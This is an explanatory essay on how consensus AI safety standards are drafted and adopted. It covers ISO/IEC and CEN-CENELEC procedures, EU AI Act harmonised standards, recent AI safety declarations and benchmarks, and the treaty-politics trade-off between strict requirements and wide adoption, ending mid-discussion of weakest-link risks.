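# How broad or narrow consensus AI safety standards should be

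## How consensus standards are made and what they do

An AI safety standard is a written set of requirements meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. It may cover how a developer assesses risks, tests a model, keeps records or responds when something goes wrong. Interested parties, which can include companies, states, regulators and campaign groups, adopt a consensus standard by general agreement. General agreement means that there is no sustained opposition, even if not everyone agrees. The standard binds only those who accept it, unless a law gives it more force, so its drafters have to decide how much to require.

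A committee writing rules for testing AI models before release could publish a demanding text or a modest one. The demanding text would require every developer to bring in outside testers and hold back any model that fails, and some members would reject it. The modest text would require each developer to run tests of its own choosing and record the results, and every member would accept it. The dispute over how broad or narrow AI safety standards should be is about whether strict requirements for a few developers do more for safety than light requirements for all of them. The outcome depends largely on how far an unhappy member can hold up the committee, which depends on what the committee means by "consensus".

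### What counts as consensus

Standards bodies use "consensus" in a technical sense. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, defines it as substantial agreement among the parties that a standard directly affects, meaning "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity" (quoted in the Laser Institute of America's *Z136 Consensus Process*). The committee must also consider every objection and try to resolve it.

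The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish technical standards for worldwide use, define consensus in their joint rulebook as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests" (ISO/IEC, 2026). Nottingham (2024) points out in *Consensus in Internet Standards* that European Union law has almost the same wording.

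The committee's leaders must use judgement to apply nearly every term in that definition. They decide case by case which interests are "concerned". An objection counts as sustained only if someone voices it at a minuted meeting, an important part of a concerned interest maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. Leaders must then try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they can record the objection and carry on, because under the rulebook sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objector can appeal.

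Unanimity is a much stricter requirement than consensus. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) defines it in *Enquiry/Formal Vote* as the absence of negative votes, so a single negative vote prevents it. Majority voting is less strict than consensus, because the larger side wins without having to answer the minority's objections.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's protocols, works by "rough consensus". According to *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), the group must address every technical objection but need not accommodate it. The group can proceed if the chair finds that it has truly weighed the objection and has good reasons to go ahead. Resnick argues that requiring full consensus would let one stubborn person stop everything by repeating "No!". The IETF does not vote, because it has no formal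 membership and nobody could say who was entitled to a ballot. A chair who wants the sense of a room may instead ask each side to hum. A group with a hundred people in favour and five against might still lack rough consensus if nobody has answered the five, while a group with five in favour and a hundred against might reach it if the hundred only repeat a point that the group has already dealt with.

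Resnick also argues that two common bargains are not consensus. In one, a tired minority gives up without getting an answer to its objection. In the other, two factions drop their objections to each other's proposals and put both into the text, which leaves two unresolved problems instead of one. He recommends that a chair ask whether anyone cannot live with an option, because asking whether everyone likes it only invites complaints.

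The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has stricter written rules. Nottingham quotes its definition of consensus, which requires that nobody in the group sustain an objection, although a chair may record dissent and move on. The W3C also tells groups to prefer the proposal that draws the weakest objections over one that most members support but a few strongly oppose. In the testing committee, that preference would favour the modest text.

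### From proposal to publication

The voting members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, not companies or individuals. National bodies that participate actively in a committee are called its P-members. Under the ISO/IEC rulebook, a standard passes through the following stages, after an optional preliminary phase for subjects that are not yet mature enough to proceed.

| Stage | What happens | Where a party can object or block |
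|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote, normally for 12 weeks, on whether to start the project | The project needs two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least four or five of them must commit experts |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | The experts must reach consensus; expanding the scope takes a two-thirds vote of the P-members |
| Committee | Members comment for 8 to 16 weeks, and redrafting continues until the chair finds consensus | Two P-members can force a meeting on the draft; leaders must try to resolve sustained opposition |
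| Enquiry | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks | The draft fails if fewer than two-thirds of P-member votes favour it, or if more than a quarter of all votes oppose it |
| Approval | All national bodies vote for six weeks on a final text | The thresholds are the same, but nobody can change the technical content any more |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes within six weeks | None |

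Consensus in the sense of "no sustained opposition" applies only to drafting. Once balloting begins, the vote count determines whether a draft passes. If thirty national bodies, all of them P-members, vote on an enquiry draft, eight votes against will defeat it even if the other twenty-two are in favour, because no more than a quarter of the votes may be negative. Eight members can therefore block the draft, but one member acting alone cannot. A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical reasons, and no member may make its approval conditional on changes.

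Expanding a standard's scope after the original proposal takes a two-thirds vote, so a party that wants the testing standard to cover misuse by criminals, for example, does best to include that in the proposal. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once by up to a year. A committee that cannot settle its technical disputes in time may publish a Technical Specification, an intermediate document used until members agree on a full standard.

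In Europe, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), the committee's chair judges whether there is consensus. If this is in doubt, the committee can decide by majority, and any sustained opposition is recorded. The draft then goes to a 12-week public enquiry, which includes a vote, and after that to an eight-week Formal Vote. If the enquiry vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes, it may skip the Formal Vote. Under CEN's voting guidance, a national body that approved a draft at enquiry should later oppose it only if the text has changed substantially or the consultant who checks it against EU law has assessed it negatively. A party that wants to stop a European standard therefore has its best chance at the enquiry.

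CEN approves a standard if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. For standards that the European Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all members and once for a core group, broadly the EU's own national bodies. If the two counts disagree, the core group's result decides. CEN's *Voting policy* attributes the separate count to a 2022 EU regulation.

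A European standard also has a stronger effect on national standards bodies than an international one. ISO and IEC members may adopt an international standard as their own, but CEN and CENELEC members must adopt a European one, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. During drafting, a "standstill" rule forbids them to publish new national standards that contradict the European text or add requirements within its scope, unless the governing Technical Board grants an exception. A modest European standard on AI testing would therefore rule out stricter national standards on the same subject, though it would not stop a parliament from legislating or a company from doing more.

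### The kinds of text and what following them brings

A formal standard from ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC is voluntary by default. Following it may reassure customers or satisfy a buyer's contract terms. It can do much more in the EU if it becomes a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of a law. According to the Commission's guidance on AI standards, it first sends a request that names the legal requirements to be covered. The request for the EU AI Act, the 2024 law on artificial intelligence, lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC then draft the standards, with Commission officials present as observers. The Commission checks each finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

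From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume it meets the matching legal requirement unless they can prove otherwise. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, deals with quality management and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. A company that follows it gains no presumption about its training data or the robustness of its system. The Commission listed the standard in October 2026, while the others were still in development, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*. Legislators had by then postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards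 were late, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

An international standard does not automatically get this benefit. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps organisations set up a management system for AI. The Commission judged that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's quality management requirements, and asked for a new European standard.

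Codes of practice under a law are made differently. The Commission organises the drafting, companies choose whether to sign, and signatories gain a recognised way to show that they comply. Examples include the EU codes on general-purpose AI models and on marking AI-generated content. A code does not carry the presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards, but signing does bring reputational benefits. The Commission planned to publish a list of signatories to the marking code, and *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules* (Mondaq) suggests that the code may become a benchmark for customers and regulators, much as B Corp accreditation has for social and environmental responsibility.

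Industry frameworks are documents in which a company, or a group of companies, sets out how it will manage the risks of its own systems, and which it can usually revise at will. A framework that one company writes for itself is not a consensus standard, since no other party has a say in it, but a standard can draw on it, and it can become part of a legal scheme. Signatories of the EU code whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a large scale, must each write a Safety and Security Framework covering topics set by the code. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must describe who holds four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

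Voluntary pledges are the least demanding for signatories. Companies or governments agree on a short public promise, often in general terms and usually with no procedure for checking compliance. A signatory gains some goodwill and risks embarrassment if it breaks the promise. If nobody monitors compliance, keeping the promise may bring it no benefit.

### Why governments use these texts, and what each party brings

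Governments rely on standards because a law can state a goal more easily than a method. A parliament can require that an AI system be robust, but deciding which tests show robustness takes engineers, and many of the engineers who know the newest systems work for the companies that build them. The EU has built its product law on this division of labour. If a law is vague, the committee writing the standard has to decide how much the law requires. In its regulation on standardisation, the European Union (2012) asks that legislation define the essential requirements precisely, so that standards bodies do not misread them.

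There are also legal and commercial reasons to use consensus standards. Nottingham notes that a White House budget office circular encourages US agencies to prefer them when buying products, and that American antitrust law on standards bodies refers to the same circular. World Trade Organization rules give international standards special status in disputes over trade barriers. Standards are also easier to revise than statutes. CEN and CENELEC must review each European standard at least every five years and each Technical Specification at least every three, though both are long intervals for a field changing as fast as AI.

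The drawback is that a committee makes choices with public consequences, largely out of public view. CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the cooperating bodies. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how EU AI standards are made.

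Companies know how their systems behave, they can pay staff to spend years on drafts, and a standard has little effect unless they adopt it. These contributions are the hardest for a committee to replace, and companies can withhold them. Companies have no vote in ISO or CEN, but CEN expects each national body to collect and balance the views of its country's industry, authorities and civil society, so a company that persuades enough national committees can still affect the vote.

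Regulators can offer legal benefits and money. The Commission has funded the drafting of AI standards through grants, and a fellowship programme it supports has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts. Regulators can also refuse to list a finished standard, or propose binding rules instead. The threat of binding rules gives companies a reason to accept a stricter standard than they would otherwise choose.

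Advocacy groups, such as consumer, environmental and civil-rights organisations, know how systems harm the people who use them or are subject to them. Their endorsement makes a text more credible to the public, and they can withhold it or campaign against the text. They have little formal power. A recognised partner organisation may send one observer to a CEN or CENELEC committee if the Technical Board approves. An organisation in liaison with an ISO or IEC committee cannot vote, but the committee must treat its comments like those of a national body. Advocacy groups can also try to convince the Commission observers who attend JTC 21's meetings that a draft falls short of the Act, and the Commission can refuse the listing.

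## Four things that "broad" and "narrow" can mean

An advocacy group that tells the Commission a draft standard is "too narrow" could mean any of several faults. The draft might leave out a risk such as discrimination. It might cover discrimination but ask companies to do only what they already do. Its wording might be so loose that nobody could show a company had broken it. Or the draft might be good, but only three companies intend to follow it. Each fault needs a different fix, and fixing one can make another worse. Adding discrimination to the list of risks covered, for instance, may drive away the few companies that meant to adopt the standard.

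### Coverage, strictness, specificity and reach

Coverage is the range of risks, systems and activities that a standard deals with. A testing standard might address every known risk but apply only to the largest models, or apply to every model but only before release. The EU AI Act limits its duties on systemic risk mainly by size. Levy and Perl (2026) explain in *Bounding the Black Box* that those duties start once a developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single calculations by a computer) to train a model.

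Strictness is the distance between what a standard requires and what a party already does. Suppose the testing committee requires 30 days of testing by an outside laboratory before each release. A company that already arranges 40 days has nothing to change, while a company that arranges 10 must add 20. So nobody can judge strictness from the text alone. Strictness can also fall without any change to the text. If customers push every company to 30 days anyway, the requirement stops adding anything.

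Specificity is how exactly a requirement is worded, and so how easily an outsider can tell whether a party met it. One check is to give two outsiders the same evidence about a company and ask each whether it complied. They may well disagree about "test the model adequately", but they will mostly agree about "publish an outside laboratory's report before release", once the standard has defined "outside". A specific requirement can also be very easy to meet, such as a duty to publish a one-page safety policy.

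Reach is the share of relevant developers or states that adopt the standard, so it depends on who counts as relevant. If 20 companies build AI models and 10 adopt a standard, its reach is 50%. But if only four of the 20 build the most advanced models and none of those four adopts it, its reach among the developers that matter most for extreme risks is zero. Press releases usually give the number of signatories but not the number who could have signed.

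Drafters who narrow a text cut its coverage, strictness or specificity in the hope of gaining reach. Enforcement is separate from these four measures because it concerns what happens after a party breaks a rule. A text could do well on all four and still carry no penalty. But enforcement depends on specificity, because a breach must be identifiable before anyone can punish it.

### Narrow but strict, broad but empty

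People use "broad" as praise and "narrow" as a complaint, so readers easily confuse a text that covers little but requires a lot with one that covers a lot but requires little.

Aviation has a rule that is narrow but strict. According to Levy and Perl, a guideline known as ARP 4754 requires that a safety-critical function such as flight control fail with a probability of no more than 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour of operation. That is about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The rule sets a numerical limit on a single property of a single kind of function. Its reach is broad, though, since Levy and Perl say that the whole industry relies on this method of certification.

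The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in 2025, proposes something similar for AI. It asks governments to agree to ban specific uses and behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow anywhere, and to enforce the bans. Such a treaty would not affect most of what AI companies do, but its bans would be absolute. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations have signed the call. Their signatures do not count as reach, because they support a future agreement but are not the parties it would bind.

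The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, Canada, 2025), from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, is the opposite kind of text. It records participants from over 100 countries and lists priorities ranging from digital divides and market concentration to jobs, energy and international cooperation. One priority is to make AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, but the statement gives no test for any of these qualities. The columnist Parmy Olson called it a vague agreement, signed by 60 countries, that did almost nothing for safety. Her verdict is fair on safety but too harsh on the statement as a whole, because the participants also launched a public-interest AI platform and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use.

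### How drafters narrow a text

Drafters have six common ways to make a text easier to accept. The examples below are invented and use the testing committee.

| Move | Example | What shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a topic | The committee deletes the section on AI systems that manipulate their users | Coverage |
| Moving a topic to an optional annex | Tests for loss of control go into an annex that companies may ignore | Coverage |
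| Lowering a threshold | A model must refuse 90 in 100 requests for weapons instructions, where the first draft had 99 | Strictness |
| Requiring a procedure instead of a result | A company must have a process for reviewing dangerous answers, where the first draft barred the model from giving them | Strictness |
| Choosing vague words | Companies must report accidents "promptly, where appropriate", where the first draft had "within 72 hours" | Specificity |
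| Exempting a party | The rules apply to every developer except state laboratories | Coverage |

Raising a threshold can also narrow a text, if the threshold determines which systems the text covers. A tenfold increase in the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would exempt every model between the old and new figures from the duties, without changing the duties themselves.

Exemptions complicate measurement because they can make a standard's reach look greater than it is. A state whose laboratories are exempt can sign the testing standard and be listed as an adopter without changing anything. Exemptions can apply to kinds of system as well as to parties. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who attributes wide exceptions in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act to industry lobbying. That article deals with which systems count as high-risk.

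Vague wording is the hardest move to spot because the topic stays in the text. In *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain, agreed to consider the importance of a proportionate approach to regulation. This "could include" classifying risks "where appropriate" and according to "national circumstances". A country could therefore comply with this wording without classifying any risks.

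### Three texts on the four measures

Three recent texts differ widely on these measures. The Paris call for AI safety and security is a declaration that states, companies and civil society groups signed on 9 November 2026. The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are ten principles that AI companies helped write after a meeting with King Charles III. AILuminate is a chatbot safety test that MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, described in 2025.

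| | Coverage | Strictness | Specificity | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris call | Dangerous misuse, loss of control and serious incidents in advanced models | Unsettled until the signatories write a common framework | Fairly low | Six states and ten companies |
| Dumfries House Principles | Almost everything, from weapons to schooling | Very low for developers | Low, with one fairly exact clause | Many of the largest US companies, informally |
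| AILuminate | Twelve kinds of harmful answer from chatbots | A deliberate minimum, with no required grade | Very high | An aim at launch |

**The Paris call.** The heads of state or government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the call, according to the list from the Canadian Prime Minister's Office in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). So did senior executives of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia, along with four civil society groups. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan, which is not on that list, as an endorser. BetaKit reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The US Treasury Secretary did attend the meeting. The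 ten companies are not all rivals at the frontier, since Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Synthesia for AI video. The call remains open to new signatories.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments, drawing on a communiqué from the French presidency. Evaluations of advanced models will focus especially on loss of control and on malicious use, above all in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Developers promised to publish what they know of their systems' capabilities, limits and risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the systems, set up ways of interrupting them, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale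 damage, including cross-border damage.

How strict this is depends on the signatory. A company that had already signed the EU code of practice, and so had to write a Safety and Security Framework, would find the clause on internal oversight familiar. A smaller company with no such framework would have more to do. Much of the content also does not exist yet. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Until somebody designs the format, nobody can tell how much work it will require.

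The companies' commitment can be read in more than one way. ABC Color reports that developers will set up mechanisms to interrupt their systems, while BetaKit reports that they will shut the systems down when things go wrong. A developer could meet the first requirement without promising to use the mechanism. Some of the difference may come from loose reporting, but the communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions regime to settle the matter (Libnanews, 2026).

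**The Dumfries House Principles.** The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, ran the drafting of these principles and published them. They cover more subjects than most texts on AI. The foundation's launch statement, which IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) appears to reprint, describes AI as an engine of human progress and calls for prudence at the frontier, human accountability, opportunities in work and education, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Developers must also address "potential existential risks", according to the Associated Press report in Gulf News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles*.

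Most of the clauses are too loose for an outsider to check. One, quoted in The National, is that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms," which leaves the proportion unspecified. The most exact passage, reported in Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), requires that decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty remain real human decisions, not ceremonial approvals. That could be demanding, but mostly for armies, courts and hospitals rather than the companies present. The principles also call for red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems, but these would need an international agreement, which leaves the hard work to governments.

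Press accounts differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories" and cites the BBC. Freedom Bunker also cites the BBC, but only for the claim that the companies agreed to the principles, and adds that none formally signed. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* also reports that they agreed. Ditchley's statement, as carried by IT-Online, lists no signatories and describes confidential discussions since September and an aim "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Most likely, the companies helped write the principles and endorsed them publicly without signing anything. The principles' informal reach would then include Google, which the Paris call lacked.

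The King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the drafting. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell which clauses were originally firmer.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 24,000 prompts written to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and the other half stays secret for the official grading. Each half has 1,000 prompts for each of twelve hazards, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, hate, defamation and breaches of privacy. A group of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small sample of the judgments. The chatbot then receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

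The first version covers twelve hazards, but it tests only single questions with single answers, in English text, so it misses harms that build up over a long conversation. The prompts imitate naive users and users with some idea of how to get round safeguards, but not expert attackers. Sexual content and specialised advice count as "contextual" hazards, which a user of the standard may leave out where they do not matter. This works much like an optional annex, but the reason is sensible, since a rule that suits a children's app would not suit every product.

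MLCommons let anyone join the working group, which chose the hazards by consensus. Ghosh and colleagues write that the list of hazards needs "broad acceptance" to be useful, and so it must be simple and understandable, with clear definitions. They call the result a "minimum of safety" for all models in all regions and expect some providers to be stricter. This shows that the designers aimed low enough in advance that no company would need to force a hazard off the list, but it doesn't show that any company did so.

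The standard is simple but also very precise. For each hazard, it describes acceptable and unacceptable answers in enough detail for paid annotators to apply it. Rules this precise can still be undemanding. An answer that gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, and annotators are told to ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, add that the user should consult a doctor, and pass on this hazard. The rule requires only a disclaimer because anyone can spot one, whereas checking a dose takes a pharmacist.

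AILuminate also has no pass mark. MLCommons grades a system, and the system's developers and buyers decide what grade is good enough. Unlike a pledge, a test could in principle reach developers who have agreed to nothing, because a tester with access to their chatbot could run similar prompts on it.

### Two companies that comply in different ways

The National reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly called for slower AI development. According to Freedom Bunker, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, opposed a coordinated pause at the September meeting in Scotland and argued that each company is responsible for deploying its own systems safely. Representatives of both companies attended the launch of principles that call for prudence at the frontier. Anthropic could cite that phrase to support slowing down, Nvidia could cite it to support leaving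 each company to take its own precautions, and both would be complying with the principles.

The two companies have agreed on something only if there is some conduct that both would call a breach. Both would probably say that releasing a powerful new model with no safety testing breaches the "prudence" clause. But no large developer claims the right to do that, so the part of the clause they agree on adds no new requirement. The rest means whatever each company already believes. In terms of the four measures, the clause is too unspecific to have any definite strictness, and its wide reach reflects agreement only on a word. Resnick's objection to factions that bundle their disputes into one text applies here too, because the companies have moved their disagreement into the meaning of "prudence" without settling it.

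A better-drafted clause can leave just as much freedom and still contain an agreement. At the Seoul AI Summit in 2024, as The Logic reported, sixteen companies committed to assess their most advanced models for potential harms and to set thresholds at which the risks become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not mitigate. The companies agreed on this procedure, but each decides for itself which risks are intolerable. One might set its threshold at a model that gives a beginner useful help with a biological weapon, and another at a model that can design a new pathogen by itself. Both would comply, though they would release very different models. Both companies would still recognise some breaches, such as setting no threshold or releasing a model that exceeds the company's own threshold without mitigating the risk.

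Critics say that current AI standards are almost all about process in this sense. Levy and Perl argue that no major framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk or gives a technical way to check that a system meets it. They count the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) among these frameworks. NIST's framework sorts the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and its supplement on generative AI suggests over 400 actions. A company could carry out all of them and still release a dangerous model. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001, described in the previous section, also concern how an organisation manages its work.

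The complaint is accurate as a description, but it doesn't show that process requirements are worthless or always vague. LaCasse reports that in December 2026 the White House's AI task force and major developers agreed on deadlines for four earlier commitments. The companies must set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. Anyone with access to a company could check whether its committee exists on that date, though this wouldn't show that the company's models are safe. LaCasse also notes that the consequences of missing a deadline are unknown.

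Drafters also have a legitimate reason to avoid requiring results, because results are hard to measure. Levy and Perl cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues, who found that leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after small changes in phrasing. A company could pass a fixed test and fail a slightly reworded one. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority choose an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies. A statistical tool would then use many slightly altered inputs to estimate an upper limit on the system's true failure rate. They demonstrate the approach on an automatic braking system. They acknowledge that it measures only a system's own errors, not deliberate attacks, and that it relies on a statistical assumption that does not hold for every kind of system. So it would offer little help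 with the malicious uses that worry the signatories of the Paris call, where an attacker keeps trying until something works.

A rule about results would not make companies behave identically either. Two drivers can obey the same speed limit at 30 and 60 miles an hour, and the limit is still meaningful. A clause can allow different ways of complying, but it fails if they include the harm it was meant to prevent. The Seoul thresholds fail in this way if a company may set its threshold as high as it likes. AILuminate's rule on medical advice is precise, but it also fails because it allows bad advice with a disclaimer.

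Vague clauses can become firmer if somebody has the authority to interpret them. Courts have long applied phrases such as "reasonable care" case by case, gradually establishing what the words require. Companies that accept a vague clause along with a body that will rule on it have agreed to something substantial, even if they disagree about what it will decide. Neither the Paris call nor the Dumfries House Principles came with such a body. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against anything in the Paris call, but that without regulators to follow it up, "it will never work".

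## Wide adoption against strict requirements

Political scientists have studied the conflict between strict rules and wide adoption mostly in treaties. A government can stay out of a treaty it dislikes, just as a company can decline a consensus standard. The common view is that stricter treaties attract fewer members, which scholars call the trade-off between depth and participation.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth in this sense is strictness applied to governments.

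### Why strict texts lose parties

Downs and his co-authors were responding to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. Those scholars concluded that enforcement matters little and that states mainly need clearer wording, advice and technical help. Downs and his co-authors replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and rarely choose ones they expect to break. They compared the mistake to that of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She hears very few wrong notes at the concerts and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that the orchestra now plays easier pieces.

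A good record of keeping AI pledges can mislead in the same way. If every signatory keeps a promise to run tests of its own choosing, the promise may have been easy to keep.

To explain why demanding treaties need penalties, the authors model two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but in any single period each gains more by keeping its own tariff high while the other's is low. As the agreed cut gets deeper, this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country goes back to high tariffs for a while. Two periods of high tariffs are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and in this example no cut above about 37% can be sustained, even if the punishment is permanent.

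A committee that cannot impose penalties can therefore expect its members to comply only with requirements they have little reason to break. One way round this is to admit only parties that are unlikely to cheat. Downs and colleagues suggest that stricter rules among reliable members might more than make up for the loss of the others, and that this may be why many demanding treaties have few members. But they do not claim to have proved this, and they say they "do not know" whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a wide community.

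Their example of a wide agreement that failed is the Mediterranean Plan, under which the countries around that sea agreed to limit pollution. The authors say the drafters reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping and leaving out any means of enforcing the rest. Pollution then increased. That increase is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the authors define a treaty's success by comparison with what would have happened without it, and they don't estimate that for the Mediterranean.

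In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash treat voluntary programmes as clubs. A company joins by changing how it works, and in return it gains the programme's good name among customers, neighbours and regulators, which non-members cannot use. It could make the same changes alone, but few outsiders would know about them. The programme does some good if the label persuades companies to do more than they would have done by themselves.

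If a club's requirements are very strict, most companies stay away, and hardly anybody recognises the label of the few that join. If they are so light that every company joins, customers can't use the label to tell companies apart. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe this conflict between attracting members and upholding standards as inherent in all clubs. The economic model in *Green Clubs* includes the further difficulty that companies enjoy a cleaner environment whether or not they help pay for it.

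The club model implies that an AI safety label will appeal most to companies whose customers ask about safety, such as those selling to hospitals or banks. A developer that gives its model away to anonymous users has much less to gain from the label, although its model may be just as dangerous.

### Counting the safety gained

How much a standard achieves depends on who adopts it, how much they have to change and whether they actually do so. A simple formula combines these:

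**Safety gained = the sum, over all adopters, of risk × (cut required × compliance − cut they would have made anyway)**

Risk here means the expected harm from a developer's systems, in any convenient unit. Compliance runs from 0, for an adopter that does nothing, to 1, for one that does everything required. An adopter that would have done more than the standard requires counts as zero.

Suppose ten developers carry 10 units of risk each. A strict standard requires a 60% cut in risk, and three developers adopt it. A mild standard requires a 15% cut, and nine adopt it. If all adopters comply and none would have cut its risk otherwise, the strict standard removes 18 units of risk and the mild one removes 13.5.

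The three developers that accept the strict standard are probably the most careful of the ten, though. If they would have made half of the cut anyway, the strict standard removes only 9 additional units of risk. The mild standard also removes less additional risk under this assumption, because the same three are presumably among its nine adopters and were already going to do more than it requires. Only the other six would change what they do, so the mild standard also adds 9 units. The table gives the units of risk removed under this and other assumptions, changing one at a time.

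| What changes | Strict standard (60% cut, three adopters) | Mild standard (15% cut, nine adopters) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 13.5 |
| The three strict adopters would have cut their risk by 30% anyway | 9 | 9 |
| Those three carry 70 of the 100 units | 42 | About 14 |
| Those three carry only 3 of the 100 units | 1.8 | About 13 |
| The strict standard's adopters make only half of the required cut | 9 | 13.5 |

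The choice between wide adoption and strict requirements depends most on how risk is distributed among developers. A strict standard with three adopters is much better if they build the most dangerous systems, and almost useless if they are small companies with cautious products. Developers with the most risk to cut often have the most to lose by adopting a strict standard, so it may be common for only the cautious companies to adopt one.

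Compliance matters almost as much. The strict standard stays ahead only while its adopters make at least three-quarters of the required cut. This assumes that risks are equal, that no one already planned to cut them, and that the mild standard's adopters comply fully. Downs and colleagues argue that stricter rules give parties more reason to cheat, so the strict standard's adopters may well fall short.

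Some treaties may have required little beyond what their parties would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that the Montreal Protocol, the widely praised 1987 agreement to phase down chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, wrote down reductions that polluters were already willing to make. They add that most of the cuts came before ratification. They make a similar criticism of the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons during the 1970s. The limits in the second agreement closely matched what each side already planned to build.

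The formula also leaves out how long a standard lasts. In the model from *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, narrow, demanding agreements last longer than broad, undemanding ones. A strict standard that removed 9 units of risk a year for ten years would reduce risk more in total than a mild one that removed 13.5 a year for five.

Nobody can measure an AI developer's risk in units like these, so the formula cannot settle an argument about a particular standard. It is useful mainly for finding the source of a disagreement. For example, two people may agree on every word of a standard but disagree about whether to support it, because one of them thinks its adopters would have done the same things anyway.

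### When one careless developer is enough

Adding up each developer's contribution works better for some kinds of harm than for others. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual efforts can combine. With total effort, everyone's contributions add up, as when several countries cut the same pollutant. With a weakest link, the least careful party sets the level of safety for everyone. If each landowner on an island builds a section of the sea wall, the lowest section determines whether the island floods. With best shot, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

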